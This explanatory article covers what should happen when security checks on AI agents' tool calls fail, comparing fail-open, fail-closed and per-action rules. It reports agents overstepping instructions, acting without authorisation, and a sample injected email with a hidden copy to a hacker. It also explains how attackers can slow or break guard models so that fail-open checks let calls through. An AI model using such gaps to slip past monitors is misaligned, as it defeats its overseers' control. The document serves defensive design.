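# What an AI agent should do when a security check fails: timeouts, network partitions, malformed output, stale policy and provider outages

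## How an agent's actions are checked and how the checks fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is ordinary software, such as a database search, an email sender or a payment system, that the model operates by writing requests called tool calls. Since a tool call can move money or delete files, many companies put security checks between the agent and its tools. A security check is any component that must judge or record a tool call, such as a rule engine, a human approver, an audit log or a guard model (a language model or classifier that judges the call).

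Outside checks are worth having because models don't reliably follow written rules. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, in which an agent with only written safety instructions broke policy at a rate of 26.67%. Agents also break rules when nobody attacks them. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a judging model found a rule-breaking call in 9.7% of unguarded runs on *τ²-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The most common fault was missing authorisation, in 572 calls. Of these, 338 changed something without the customer's confirmation and 268 involved something the customer did not own (some did both).

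Tools often return no error when an agent's action is wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran a cheap older model on the benchmark's airline tasks and found that 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the booking database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, their checks still stopped at least one call in 43 of 250 runs.

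The checks can fail too. A guard model may respond late, or a network fault may cut the agent off from its rule engine. The company then doesn't know whether the waiting action is acceptable.

### The shop agent

An invented online shop serves as the example throughout. Its customer-service agent can take five actions:

- look up an order
- message a customer
- refund $40
- refund $4,000
- suspend an account reported stolen

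A lookup changes nothing, but a message can't be unsent. The two refunds use the same tool and differ only in amount. Suspending an account differs from the other actions because it protects the customer, and a thief can keep spending until the account is suspended. The harm to the shop from wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing a call therefore differs in each case.

The shop has four checks. A rule engine checks every call, a guard model reads outgoing messages and refund requests, a staff member must approve any refund above $100, and an audit log records everything. Sorting actions by risk like this is common while the checks are working. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, described a similar scheme in which read-only queries may run automatically, writes may need approval,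 and the system can block destructive actions outright.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The model reads the message and proposes a call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface in which a tool server sends the agent a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. A client program forwards the model's request. At this point the request is only text, and no refund has been issued. The model may have picked the wrong order, or it may be following instructions that an attacker hid in an email. The checks exist to catch these agent errors.

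The verdict then goes to the enforcement point, the code between the agent and the tool that carries it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a wider move from access control, which governs who may reach which data, to action control, which governs what a program may do at the moment it acts. MCP has no built-in enforcement point, as Microsoft points out, so an organization using it has to add one. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, puts it in a gateway in front of the tools.

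An enforcement point fails if an agent can reach any tool by a route that bypasses it, and it can also crash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, requires every command to pass through an authorisation step before it reaches the robot's actuators. If that step crashes, the robot must not execute the model's raw command.

The enforcement point sends the call to a decision service, which returns a verdict. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) specifies a request containing the tool's name, the arguments, the context, the remaining budget and some metadata. Its decision service can allow the call, deny it, require a person's approval or transform it, for example by removing a secret. Only the first three verdicts matter for what follows.

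A rule engine does this quickly. Microsoft measured less than a millisecond of added delay per call for typical rule sets. Guard models are slower, and their response times vary more. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) used one to screen prompts for confidential data before they reached a coding agent. The median response took 669 milliseconds, and one in twenty took about 2.4 seconds or longer.

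Guard models are now in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a classifier would judge the coding agent's actions by default on most subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Other calls go to a fast yes-or-no filter, and only those it flags get a second pass with written reasoning.

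In Anthropic's own test, the two passes together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. These misses were wrong verdicts from a working check, so rules for handling outages won't prevent them. The decision step can also fail by producing no verdict or by applying outdated rules.

A denial has to reach the agent in a form it can use. In Claude Code, it comes back as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the model and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process. *Secure Agents*, a developer's blog post, describes a less careful design. A policy server refused a cancellation with the web error code 403, and the agent treated the refusal as a connection failure. It retried, gave up and apologised.

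For a $4,000 refund, the verdict is "ask a person". AWS recommends pausing the workflow, sending an approval request and resuming only if somebody responds before a deadline. This fails when nobody responds, so AWS also calls for an escalation path to keep an unanswered request from blocking a legitimate action.

People can also approve actions without reading the prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An approver who clicks through everything still returns valid verdicts, so the enforcement point receives no error to respond to.

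The tool runs next, and an unanswered request is more serious at this stage. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists several ways the agent can be wrong about what happened. The connection may time out after the payment system has already paid the $40. A compound action may complete only in part. A follow-up read may return the old state after the change has gone through. Asking the rule engine about the lamp twice is harmless because the check moves no money, but sending the refund twice may pay the customer twice. So before retrying, the agent needs to know whether the check or the tool failed to respond.

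The audit log should hold two entries for each action. In Sigdel and Baral's procedure, the system records the decision before the tool runs and the outcome afterwards. If a decision has no matching outcome, the shop knows that a refund may have gone through without confirmation. The log can also fill up or become unreachable. If the shop's policy requires a record of every refund, a broken log raises the same problem as a broken rule engine, even though the log isn't used to decide whether a refund is allowed.

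### No verdict, fail open, fail closed and hold

When the power fails, the card reader on an electric door lock can't accept or refuse anyone's card, so the lock's design determines whether the door stays locked. Some locks unlock so that people can escape a fire, and others stay locked to keep strangers out.

That last condition is "no verdict": a check was due and gave no usable answer. To fail open is to let the action run when there is no verdict, as the unlocked door does. To fail closed is to refuse it. A hold keeps the action waiting until the check recovers, a person decides or a deadline passes, much as a visitor might wait outside for a porter. A failure rule is the written instruction for what happens to a given action when a given check fails in a given way. (The lock trade calls the unlocking design "fail-safe", which makes sense in a fire and is misleading in front of a payment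 system, so it is better to avoid the term.)

A denial is a judgement about the refund, so sending the same request again should not change it. A system that fails closed refuses because it has no verdict. That refusal doesn't show whether the refund should be allowed, and the same request may pass a minute later. Both look the same to the customer with the broken lamp, who gets no money in either case.

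*ACAL Core v1.0*, a draft access-control standard from the industry body OASIS, requires a decision service that cannot decide to return "Indeterminate", which is separate from both permit and deny. Its examples of causes include network errors while fetching policies and syntax errors in the request. *XACML v4.0*, a related OASIS draft from 2024, does not define what the basic kind of enforcement point should do after an "Indeterminate" result.

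If code has no separate value for a check that returns no valid decision, it will still either allow or block the action, often without anyone having intended that result. The pseudocode of Sigdel and Baral stops a call after a denial or a rejected approval and runs the tool in every other case. If implemented exactly as written, it would let the refund through when the decision service returned an unexpected value. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found a similar gap in a shipped product, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, where an optional policy check turns an empty, unreadable or failed reply into an ordinary "allow".

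### Five kinds of failure

A failure rule can respond only to what reaches the enforcement point, so it makes sense to sort failures that way.

| Kind | What reaches the enforcement point | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No answer within the time limit | The guard model is overloaded and has not finished judging the $40 refund |
| Network partition | No route to the check | A broken link separates the agent from the rule engine, while the payment system still works |
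| Malformed output | An answer it cannot use | The guard model returns half a sentence where the code expects "allow" or "deny" |
| Stale policy | A normal-looking answer from old, missing or corrupted rules | The rule engine allows a refund under a limit that the shop has since lowered |
| Provider outage | Errors or silence from a supplier that is down for everyone | The company that hosts the guard model is offline, so every call that needs it lacks a verdict |

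From a single call, an agent may be unable to tell a provider outage from a timeout or a network partition. The difference shows up across many calls or on the provider's status page. It matters because a retry may help when one response is slow, but it will not help while the provider is down for all its customers.

Stale policy is hard to detect because it gives no error signal. Suppose the shop lowers its limit for refunds without human approval from $100 to $25 at noon, after a wave of fraud, but the rule engine keeps using the morning's copy. When the request for $40 arrives at one o'clock, the engine promptly returns a well-formed "allow". The enforcement point has received a verdict, so a rule for missing verdicts never applies, whether it says to fail open or closed. To detect the failure, the shop needs other evidence, such as the age of the rules behind the answer.

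### Three positions

Designers have taken three positions on what should happen when the checking layer crashes. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, presents only two options, which are to let the agent run unmonitored or to halt all actions.

Some systems block everything that lacks a verdict. Park and colleagues' prompt filter, for example, blocks after a timeout, a network error, an unreadable reply or an unknown label. Other systems let work continue. If a check crashes in Reddy and colleagues' software, the software records the error and runs the original call. Still others decide action by action. *AuthGuard-R* rejects ordinary robot missions when a check fails but allows advance authorisation for a few emergency actions, such as stopping motion or calling for human help.

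## The case for blocking every action when a check fails

The view that a failed check should block everything rests on one of the oldest principles in computer security. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for computers that several people share. One of these, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults": a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it. (Here "fail-safe" means refusing, the opposite of what it means in the lock trade.)

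Saltzer and Schroeder argue that nobody who designs a large system thinks carefully about every object in it, so some requests will arrive that no rule anticipates. Suppose the shop's programmer forgets about gift-card refunds. If the rule engine works from a list of what the agent may do, it refuses all of them, customers complain, and the programmer adds the missing rule. If it works from a list of what the agent may not do, every gift-card refund goes through, including the fraudulent ones, and nobody has a reason to look. Saltzer and Schroeder call a mistaken refusal safe because people detect it quickly, whereas mistaken access may go unnoticed in normal use.

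Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about flawed rules, but their principle of fail-safe defaults extends easily to checks that stop answering. When a check crashes, the system has no grounds to grant access, so under that principle it should refuse. Another of their eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A shop that lets refunds through while its rule engine restarts breaks both principles.

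### How current systems refuse

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit includes an engine that checks an agent's actions against rules. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a short record of one design decision from April, requires the engine to deny the action after any unexpected error, including malformed input, a timeout in another service that the engine calls, a broken search pattern in a rule, or any other unhandled fault. The engine also writes an audit entry marked as an error, and it has no setting that makes it fail open.

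Microsoft gives two main reasons for blocking every action when a check fails. If errors led to approval, an attacker who could trigger them could bypass every rule at once. People also notice wrongful denials and fix the cause, whereas wrongful approvals go unnoticed. Blocking also lets the operator trust that an "allow" means the engine evaluated the rules. Microsoft accepts that a configuration bug will block legitimate actions until somebody fixes it, though the record has no figures on how often this happens.

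The visibility argument is stronger when the people who hear about a failure can fix it. A broken search pattern fails the same way every time, and the person who wrote it can correct it. If the guard model's supplier is offline, the shop will learn from complaints that something is wrong, but the complaints won't bring the supplier back any sooner.

Refusing after errors is also harder to implement than it sounds, because a rule can turn an error into permission. Suppose the shop's rule is to pay a refund unless the account has a fraud flag. If the fraud lookup fails and the code records the result as "false", the engine treats the account as unflagged and returns an ordinary "allow". *LEANGUARD* avoids this by keeping errors distinct from "false" and allowing a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error.

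The prompt filter that Park and colleagues built waits ten seconds by default and then blocks the prompt. They argue that confidential data can't be recovered once it leaves the company, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer. In their final test of 927 prompts, the filter blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones and missed 13 of the 368 sensitive ones.

Those errors come with having the check at all, even when it works. Park and colleagues give no separate figure for blocks caused by timeouts or outages. The closest figure they give is that about 10% of the guard model's replies were not in the required format, though two of the other three models they tried returned the right format every time. A strict reading of the blocking rule would have refused all the prompts with malformed replies, disrupting developers far more than the 3.0% did. Instead, a more tolerant parser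 extracted the answers. The measured disruption was therefore low partly because the parser kept these failures from triggering the blocking rule.

Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, goes further and puts the check in a gateway inside the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to the rest of the machine. Son does this because a malicious instruction may turn the agent into an attacker, and an agent can skip or alter a safety library that runs inside its own process. The gateway runs several quick rule-based checks, then uses a language model to judge whether the tool call is dangerous. No call can pass the gateway without the model's check, so if the model is unavailable, the gateway denies all tool calls system-wide until the model recovers.

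For one experiment, Son wrote and labelled 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous. The full gateway caught 30 of the 37. With the language model removed, the remaining checks caught 10, which is roughly how the gateway would perform if it skipped the model during an outage instead of blocking every action. The test is small and Son also built the system, but the gap is wide, and it is the most direct measurement supporting the blocking view.

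The full gateway also blocked 9 of the 64 harmless calls. Each judgement took between 332 and 556 milliseconds, depending on the model. Since the gateway judges one call at a time, it can handle about 2.8 calls a second in its default configuration. All agents on the machine share one queue, so one busy agent slows the checks for the others.

### Failures that an opponent causes

If checks failed at random, failing open would often be tolerable. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 refund requests, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the guard model gives no verdict on 1% of requests. About 1,000 requests would then go through unchecked, and only about one of them would be fraudulent.

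Now suppose the fraudsters can make the check fail on their own requests. All 100 fraudulent requests then arrive without a verdict, along with about 999 honest ones whose checks failed by chance. The overall failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, so the shop's monitoring may show nothing unusual. But if the shop fails open, the guard model no longer stops any fraud. The fraudulent share of requests without a verdict rises from about one in 1,000 to about one in eleven.

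The main argument for blocking is that an attacker may be able to make the check fail. Failures then cluster on the calls that most need checking, so the check's average reliability doesn't show how much protection it gives. If a shop blocks every action when its fraud check fails, a fraudster who breaks the check is still refused.

How widely the argument applies depends on who can cause each failure. A guard model reads text written by strangers, such as customer emails, so anyone who can write to the agent has some influence over the guard model's input. A customer who wants a refund for a lamp ordinarily can't break the cable between the shop and its rule engine. But attackers can exploit an outage they didn't cause by sending their requests while it lasts, if it is noticeable from outside and the shop is known to fail open.

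### Revoked certificates in web browsers

Web browsers faced this problem long before AI agents did. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed document that ties the site's name to an encryption key. If somebody steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires. Revoking a certificate doesn't change it, so the browser has to find out about the revocation separately.

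For years, browsers usually checked whether a certificate had been revoked by asking its issuer during the visit, through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If no answer came, they accepted the certificate anyway. Browser engineers call this soft-fail, a form of failing open. Rejecting the certificate would be hard-fail.

Under soft-fail, a browser accepts a website's certificate when it can't check whether the certificate has been revoked. ImperialViolet (2012), a blog by an engineer working on Google's Chrome browser, compared this to a seat-belt that snaps when you crash, because it may work 99% of the time but only when nobody needs it. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) explained that an attacker can misuse a stolen key only if they can intercept traffic between the victim and the website, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the revocation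 check too. In the less common cases where they can't block it, they have other ways to get past it, so the post concluded that the check was useless in browsers.

The same post describes a setting where soft-fail is useful. An attacker can email somebody a malicious program with a revoked signature without controlling the victim's network. A revocation check makes this attack much harder, even if the check fails open, because the attacker must now control the network too. The value of a fail-open check therefore depends on whether the attack already gives the attacker the power to make the check fail.

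Browsers didn't switch to hard-fail once this was understood, and ImperialViolet explains why. Connections to revocation servers sometimes fail for innocent reasons. For example, hotel networks often have login pages that need certificates but block access to those servers. If every browser refused to connect without an answer, taking a revocation server offline would also take down many websites, so the servers would become targets. A commenter on denschub's Mozilla bug report, *Sites serving revoked TLS certificates*, wrote that about 10% of OCSP checks fail because of network errors. People would probably have abandoned a browser that blocked a page each time.

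Browser makers eventually stopped relying on a live answer. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, generally makes no online checks and instead receives a list of selected revocations. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), recent lists held about 35,000 of the four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Since version 137, desktop Firefox has kept a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. It updates this record every 12 hours, downloads about 300 kilobytes a day to do so, and looks up each certificate on the user's computer. Mozilla planned to end OCSP checks in version 142 for domain-validated certificates, for which the issuer confirms only that the applicant controls the web address.

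The certificate issuer Let's Encrypt also changed course. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, announced that it had turned off its OCSP service on 6 August, mainly because the checks reveal which websites people visit. heise online's *Let's Encrypt* reports that the issuer now offers everyone certificates that last 160 hours. A thief can use the key to one of these for less than a week, even if no browser receives notice of the theft. In 2014, ImperialViolet had suggested short-lived certificates as a solution.

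The history partly supports blocking. Failing open gave almost no protection against an attacker who controlled the failure. But blocking was impractical while one check in ten failed for reasons other than an attack, and browsers became stricter only after their makers found a check that rarely fails. But the new check relies on a local record that can be up to 12 hours out of date.

### How cheap a refusal has to be

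Blocking every action when a check fails makes sense if refusing any of them does little harm. That requires a refusal to leave matters roughly as they were, so that the action can go ahead later. The $40 refund meets this condition, because the customer with the broken lamp only waits a little longer. Suspending a stolen account doesn't, and here the argument from provoked failures is a reason against blocking, since a thief who can break the check benefits when the agent refuses to suspend the account. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves count "denial of use", such as crashing a system so that its rightful users can't work, as one of three kinds of security violation.

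Failures must also be rare during normal operation. *LEANGUARD* has some of the few measurements of this. On DTap, a benchmark that tests agents against malicious instructions, agents using the guard failed 1,918 harmless tasks that they had completed without it. In 103 of these, about 5%, the guard's first intervention was a fail-closed error, for example because it could not work out what a call would do. In nearly all the others, the first intervention was an ordinary denial under a deliberately strict policy. In the simulated customer-service tasks, 72 of the 1,702 blocked calls were blocked because of a fault in how the software handled prices. Failures therefore caused a small share of the lost tasks and blocked calls, which counts in favour of blocking. But neither test included an outage, when every call that needs the unavailable check would fail.

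The downside of blocking also depends on how the agent responds. In the same customer-service tasks, agents that were told only that a call had not run often sent it again. When the guard also named the broken rule and added a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. When a check returns no verdict, the agent should likewise be told that the check failed, not only that the call was denied.

Finally, somebody has to notice the refusals. A developer whose prompt is blocked by a filter sees the problem at once, but a shop agent working overnight may apologise to forty customers before any employee reads the log. It may also give them the wrong reason, like the agent described earlier that mistook a refusal for a connection failure. Microsoft marks errors separately in the audit log, but this helps only if the marking triggers an alert or a person sees it.

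Several people who favour blocking allow exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder say that their principles serve best as warnings, not absolute rules. They call for careful review of any design that departs from one, though the review may find the departure harmless. Son's gateway lets read-only requests for the list of tools through without a verdict. To block fewer harmless calls, it also allows those that the model rates as dangerous with a confidence between 0.70 and 0.90, and logs a warning. Microsoft's toolkit makes no exception for any type of action, so after an evaluation error it would deny an order lookup as well as a $4,000 refund.

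## The case for letting actions continue when a check fails

If the rule engine crashes and the shop's agent then refuses to look up an order, the refusal protects nobody, and a customer asking about a parcel gets no answer. Several companies that run large computer systems have concluded from their own outages that some work should continue when a check fails. *Lesson in Kubelings*, an iximiuz Labs tutorial for engineers, bluntly recommends failing open for most policy checks, unless you can prove that the check is more available than the thing it guards. Its reason is that skipping a check during a rare outage does less damage than freezing every change.

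### Small failure rates add up over long tasks

A check that fails once in a thousand calls sounds reliable, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task. Suppose a task needs 200 checked calls, each with a 0.1% chance of getting no verdict, and suppose the failures are independent. One call gets its verdict with probability 0.999, so all 200 get theirs with probability

0.999^200 ≈ 0.819

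In the remaining 18.1% of tasks, the check fails to return a verdict at least once. If the agent abandons every such task, the company loses nearly one task in five, even though the check works 99.9% of the time. To limit the loss to 1% of tasks, the company would need a check that fails on no more than about one call in 20,000.

The problem matters most for agents that work for hours. It is much smaller for the shop's agent, which may need only five calls to settle a complaint. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the enforcement point retries a failed check once.

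| Checked calls in the task | Tasks with a missing verdict | The same, with one retry of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.005% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% |

This argument applies to every kind of action because it doesn't depend on what the calls do. But it supports only continuing the task after a first missing verdict, not running the call unchecked. The enforcement point can retry the check, and if the second attempt also has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, both attempts fail only once in a million calls.

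Real failures often come in clusters. If the same 0.1% came from a single outage of just under nine hours in a year, an hour-long task would have only about a 0.11% chance of overlapping with it. Far fewer tasks would be affected, but those that were might get no verdicts for hours, and an immediate retry wouldn't help. The 18% figure therefore depends on failures being scattered, and retries fix most scattered failures. The calculation doesn't help in deciding whether to refuse, hold or continue during a long outage.

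The risk of failing open grows in the same way. Without retries, 18% of the 200-call tasks would include at least one unchecked action.

### When refusing does the harm

Blocking an action when the agent is halfway through a task often changes the situation, although the case for blocking assumes that a refusal leaves matters roughly as they were. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that $40 is on its way, and the check then fails on the refund itself. Blocking the refund makes that message false. A failed check can also leave whole orders unfinished. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) warned that some transactions through the company's web checkout might not be completing, after a checking service at its supplier, Google, had crashed.

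Failing open is one way to avoid half-finished work. Another is for the shop to get verdicts on both the message and the refund before it carries out either, so that if the check is down, the agent hasn't promised anything yet.

The stolen account is a better case for failing open, because waiting helps the thief. If the agent wrongly suspends the account without a verdict, a staff member can restore access and apologise. A prankster who learned that suspensions go through unchecked during an outage could still report other people's accounts as stolen. The argument therefore applies to protective actions that someone can easily undo, but not to refunds.

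Refusing actions when a check fails can also block repairs to the check itself. The best-documented examples come from Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Every change to a cluster goes through its API server. An operator can make the API server consult another program, called an admission webhook, before it accepts a change. For example, a webhook could reject any new program that lacks a required label.

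Each webhook has a `failurePolicy` setting, which applies when the webhook times out or returns an error. With `Fail`, the API server rejects the request, and with `Ignore` it lets the request through. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives `Fail` as the default.

The trouble is that a webhook usually runs inside the cluster it guards. Notist's *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)*, the slides of an engineer's talk, describes an incident with Kyverno, a program that checks changes against a company's policies. The deadlock works like this:

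1. Every running copy of Kyverno stops.
2. The cluster tries to start new copies. Starting a program is a change, so the API server asks Kyverno to approve it.
3. No copy is running, so the request returns an error.
4. The API server rejects the new copies, and Kyverno stays down.

Every other change that needed Kyverno's approval was stuck too. Kubebuilder's *Webhook bootstrap problem* describes the same loop during installation, when a new webhook blocks the first copy of the program that is supposed to run it.

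*Kyverno killed my API server. Again* (zwindler, 2026) describes a worse version, in which the API server itself couldn't start. The server was waiting for Kyverno to approve a network setting, but it could only reach Kyverno over network routes that depended on that setting. It kept crashing and restarting, and zwindler, an engineer, found that the usual workaround didn't help.

An AI agent that restarts failed services would hit the same problem if the rule engine had to approve its own restart. But the remedy can be much narrower than failing open. Kubernetes advises operators to exempt the part of the cluster where the webhook runs, so that new copies can start without its approval while the API server still refuses other unchecked changes. It also advises limiting access to that part of the cluster, since people with access could use the exemption to bypass the check.

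Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects website traffic, secures its own infrastructure with its own products, so a network-wide outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the company has since built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised emergency procedures in April 2026. Engineers still need authorisation during an outage, but they get it from a system that doesn't depend on the broken one, which avoids the deadlock without letting ordinary actions run unchecked.

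### A check that everything depends on

On 12 June 2025, a crash in Service Control disrupted much of Google Cloud. Service Control is part of the system that checks whether each incoming request is authorised, complies with policy and falls within the customer's usage quota. Google's incident report, which Ventrata reposted in full, traces the fault to code that Google had added two weeks earlier for extra quota checks.

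The new code crashed when it read a blank field. Google had released it region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control then crashed in every region, restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

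Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty part within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one large American region, all the restarting copies of Service Control read from the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google (2025) reported that the incident lasted three hours and affected more than 70 Cloud products and ten Workspace products, including Gmail and Google Drive. Rented machines that were already running kept working. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) recorded problems at Google customers Spotify and Fitbit, and GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reported 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption at GitLab, another customer and a service for storing and building software. Google's first public notice came about an hour late because its status page depended on the broken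 systems.

Google promised to separate Service Control's functions from one another and make them fail open, so that Service Control can still serve requests when one check fails. It also promised to improve its testing of error handling, so that its code would "if need be fail open".

Letting actions continue is clearly right when a quota check fails. If Google had skipped the check for three hours, some customers would have used more than their share of computing power, a much smaller problem than a worldwide outage. Google ended the outage by bypassing the quota check. Skipping an authorisation check, however, could let a stranger read a company's files. Google's promise doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of check, though separating the functions would at least let Google treat them differently.

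Cloudflare's outages later that year show the same division. Prince (2025) explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a file used to recognise automated visitors had doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the module that read it. Because customers' traffic passed through the same software, visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours. The module scored visitors, and many of the sites could have operated without those scores during the outage.

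In the same outage, Cloudflare's email filter and its login service for internal applications responded differently, as most companies would want. The email filter lost one of its sources of information but continued to deliver mail. It caught spam less accurately, but Cloudflare saw no critical harm to customers. The login service refused most new logins, which was disruptive, but nobody whose login failed got into an application.

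A bug in the code that evaluates firewall rules caused a second outage on 5 December, which affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) then said it had applied its "hard-fail logic" incorrectly. It promised to fall back on a known good configuration or pass traffic without a score, and expected to let customers of some services choose between failing open and failing closed. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had reviewed the failure cases one by one. Its bot detection now goes back to an older configuration if it can't read a new one, and fails open only if the older one is missing too. For other products, the choice depends on whether reduced service is better than none.

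AI safety checks can stop every service that depends on them in the same way. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models, and companies using the models through Google Cloud got more errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The failures spread to products built on the models, including a customer-service agent builder. Google Cloud (2026) listed stricter validation before changes and better alerts as remedies, but not failing open, which Google had promised for Service Control eight months earlier.

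These outages support isolating all checks, so that a crash in one doesn't disable the others or the software that carries the traffic. Once a check is isolated, its owner can decide what to do when it fails. The outages are also good evidence for failing open on quotas and visitor scores, where a few hours of missing verdicts do little harm.

### Checks that add to other controls

Some checks only look for problems that other controls may also catch. In September 2025, Microsoft released a preview of one such check for Copilot Studio, its product for building AI agents. The feature lets a company connect an outside monitoring system to its agents. Before an agent uses a tool, Copilot Studio sends the monitor the user's prompt, the chat history, the tool's details and the values the agent would pass to the tool. The monitor has one second to approve or block the action. At launch, Copilot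 Studio ran the tool if the monitor didn't respond in time.

Microsoft has since added a setting for what happens when the monitor answers late or returns an error. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent still continues by default, but administrators can choose to block the query instead. *Copilot Studio*, a setup guide from the security supplier Pangea, calls these options fail-open and fail-closed.

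The documentation isn't entirely consistent. A note on the page that introduces the setting still states that the tool runs whenever no decision arrives within one second, and it doesn't mention the blocking option. Microsoft's instructions for monitor developers contain the same unqualified rule. A company that chooses to block should therefore test the setting with a slow monitor before relying on it.

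The natural defence of letting actions continue by default is that agents built in Copilot Studio already have protections against malicious instructions from users or from outside material such as documents. Microsoft describes the monitor as an additional layer. If the monitor doesn't respond, the agent is no less protected than one that never had a monitor.

Google made a similar choice for Model Armor, a service that screens the inputs and outputs of AI models. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that requests continue unscreened if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, though configuration errors, such as missing permissions, still produce an error report. Claude Code's hooks let users add their own checks to the coding agent, which also continues by default when a hook fails.

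Comparing an agent whose monitor has failed with one that never had a monitor somewhat understates the risk. Companies connect a monitor because they think the built-in protections aren't enough, and Microsoft marketed the feature to them on that basis. They may also trust a monitored agent with more powerful tools. Microsoft's *Runtime risk realtime defense securing AI agents* (2026) describes an agent's abilities as effectively equivalent to running code in the company's systems, since a tool call can change records or send emails.

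In an example from Microsoft's developer instructions, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent prepares a message with a hidden copy to a hacker's address. The sample monitor spots the address and blocks the email. Under the default setting, if the monitor took 1.1 seconds to answer, the agent would start sending the email before the answer arrived.

One second is also a short time limit for a language model. A monitor as slow as the guard model that Park and colleagues timed would leave at least 5% of actions unjudged even without an outage. Provoked failures are a problem here too, because if actions continue by default, an attacker who can slow the monitor down gets the same result as an approval.

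Some Kubernetes webhooks modify a request instead of judging it, for example by adding a missing setting. Kubernetes recommends letting these fail open and having a separate check examine the finished request. If the modifying webhook is down, requests that already comply still go through, and the later check rejects those that don't. For clusters with several webhooks, Kubernetes (2022) suggested that critical controls might fail closed and less critical ones fail open.

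Failing open is safe in the Kubernetes design because another working control would stop the same harm. Calling a check an "additional layer" doesn't guarantee this, because it may still be the only check for a particular problem. If the shop's guard model fails on a $4,000 refund, for example, the rule engine still applies the shop's limits and a staff member still has to approve the payment, so continuing to the approval step is reasonable, provided the staff member reads the request. If the guard model fails on an outgoing message, the rule engine still runs but can't detect whether the text reveals another customer's address, and no other check examines the message before it is sent.

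## The case for deciding action by action

The shop's actions differ too much for one setting to suit the whole agent. The shop can instead choose a response for each kind of action by comparing its expected loss if the call runs unchecked with its expected loss if the call doesn't run.

### The cost rule

Let q be the chance that a working check would have refused the call. Let H be the harm if such a call runs, and C the loss from refusing a legitimate one, such as a missed sale or a customer's wasted time. Assume for now that the check refuses only bad calls.

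If the call runs without a verdict, it does harm H with probability q, so the expected loss is q × H. If the system refuses it, the call was legitimate with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is (1 − q) × C. The shop should therefore run the call unchecked only if

q × H < (1 − q) × C

The figures below are invented. They also assume that no other check would catch a bad call.

| Action | q | H | C | Expected loss if it runs | Expected loss if refused | Cheaper response |
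|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.001 | $50 | $1 | $0.05 | $1.00 | Run |
| Refund $4,000 | 0.01 | $4,000 | $5 | $40.00 | $4.95 | Hold |
| Suspend an account reported stolen | 0.02 | $30 | $500 | $0.60 | $490.00 | Run |

C is only $5 for the large refund because an honest customer still gets the money, just later. That is why the table lists "hold" instead of a refusal. For the suspension, H is the trouble of wrongly locking out an honest customer, and C is what a thief might spend before somebody suspends the account.

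Now suppose an outage covers 1,000 lookups, ten of these refunds and one suspension.

| Setting | Lookups | Refunds | Suspension | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | $50 | $400 | $0.60 | about $451 |
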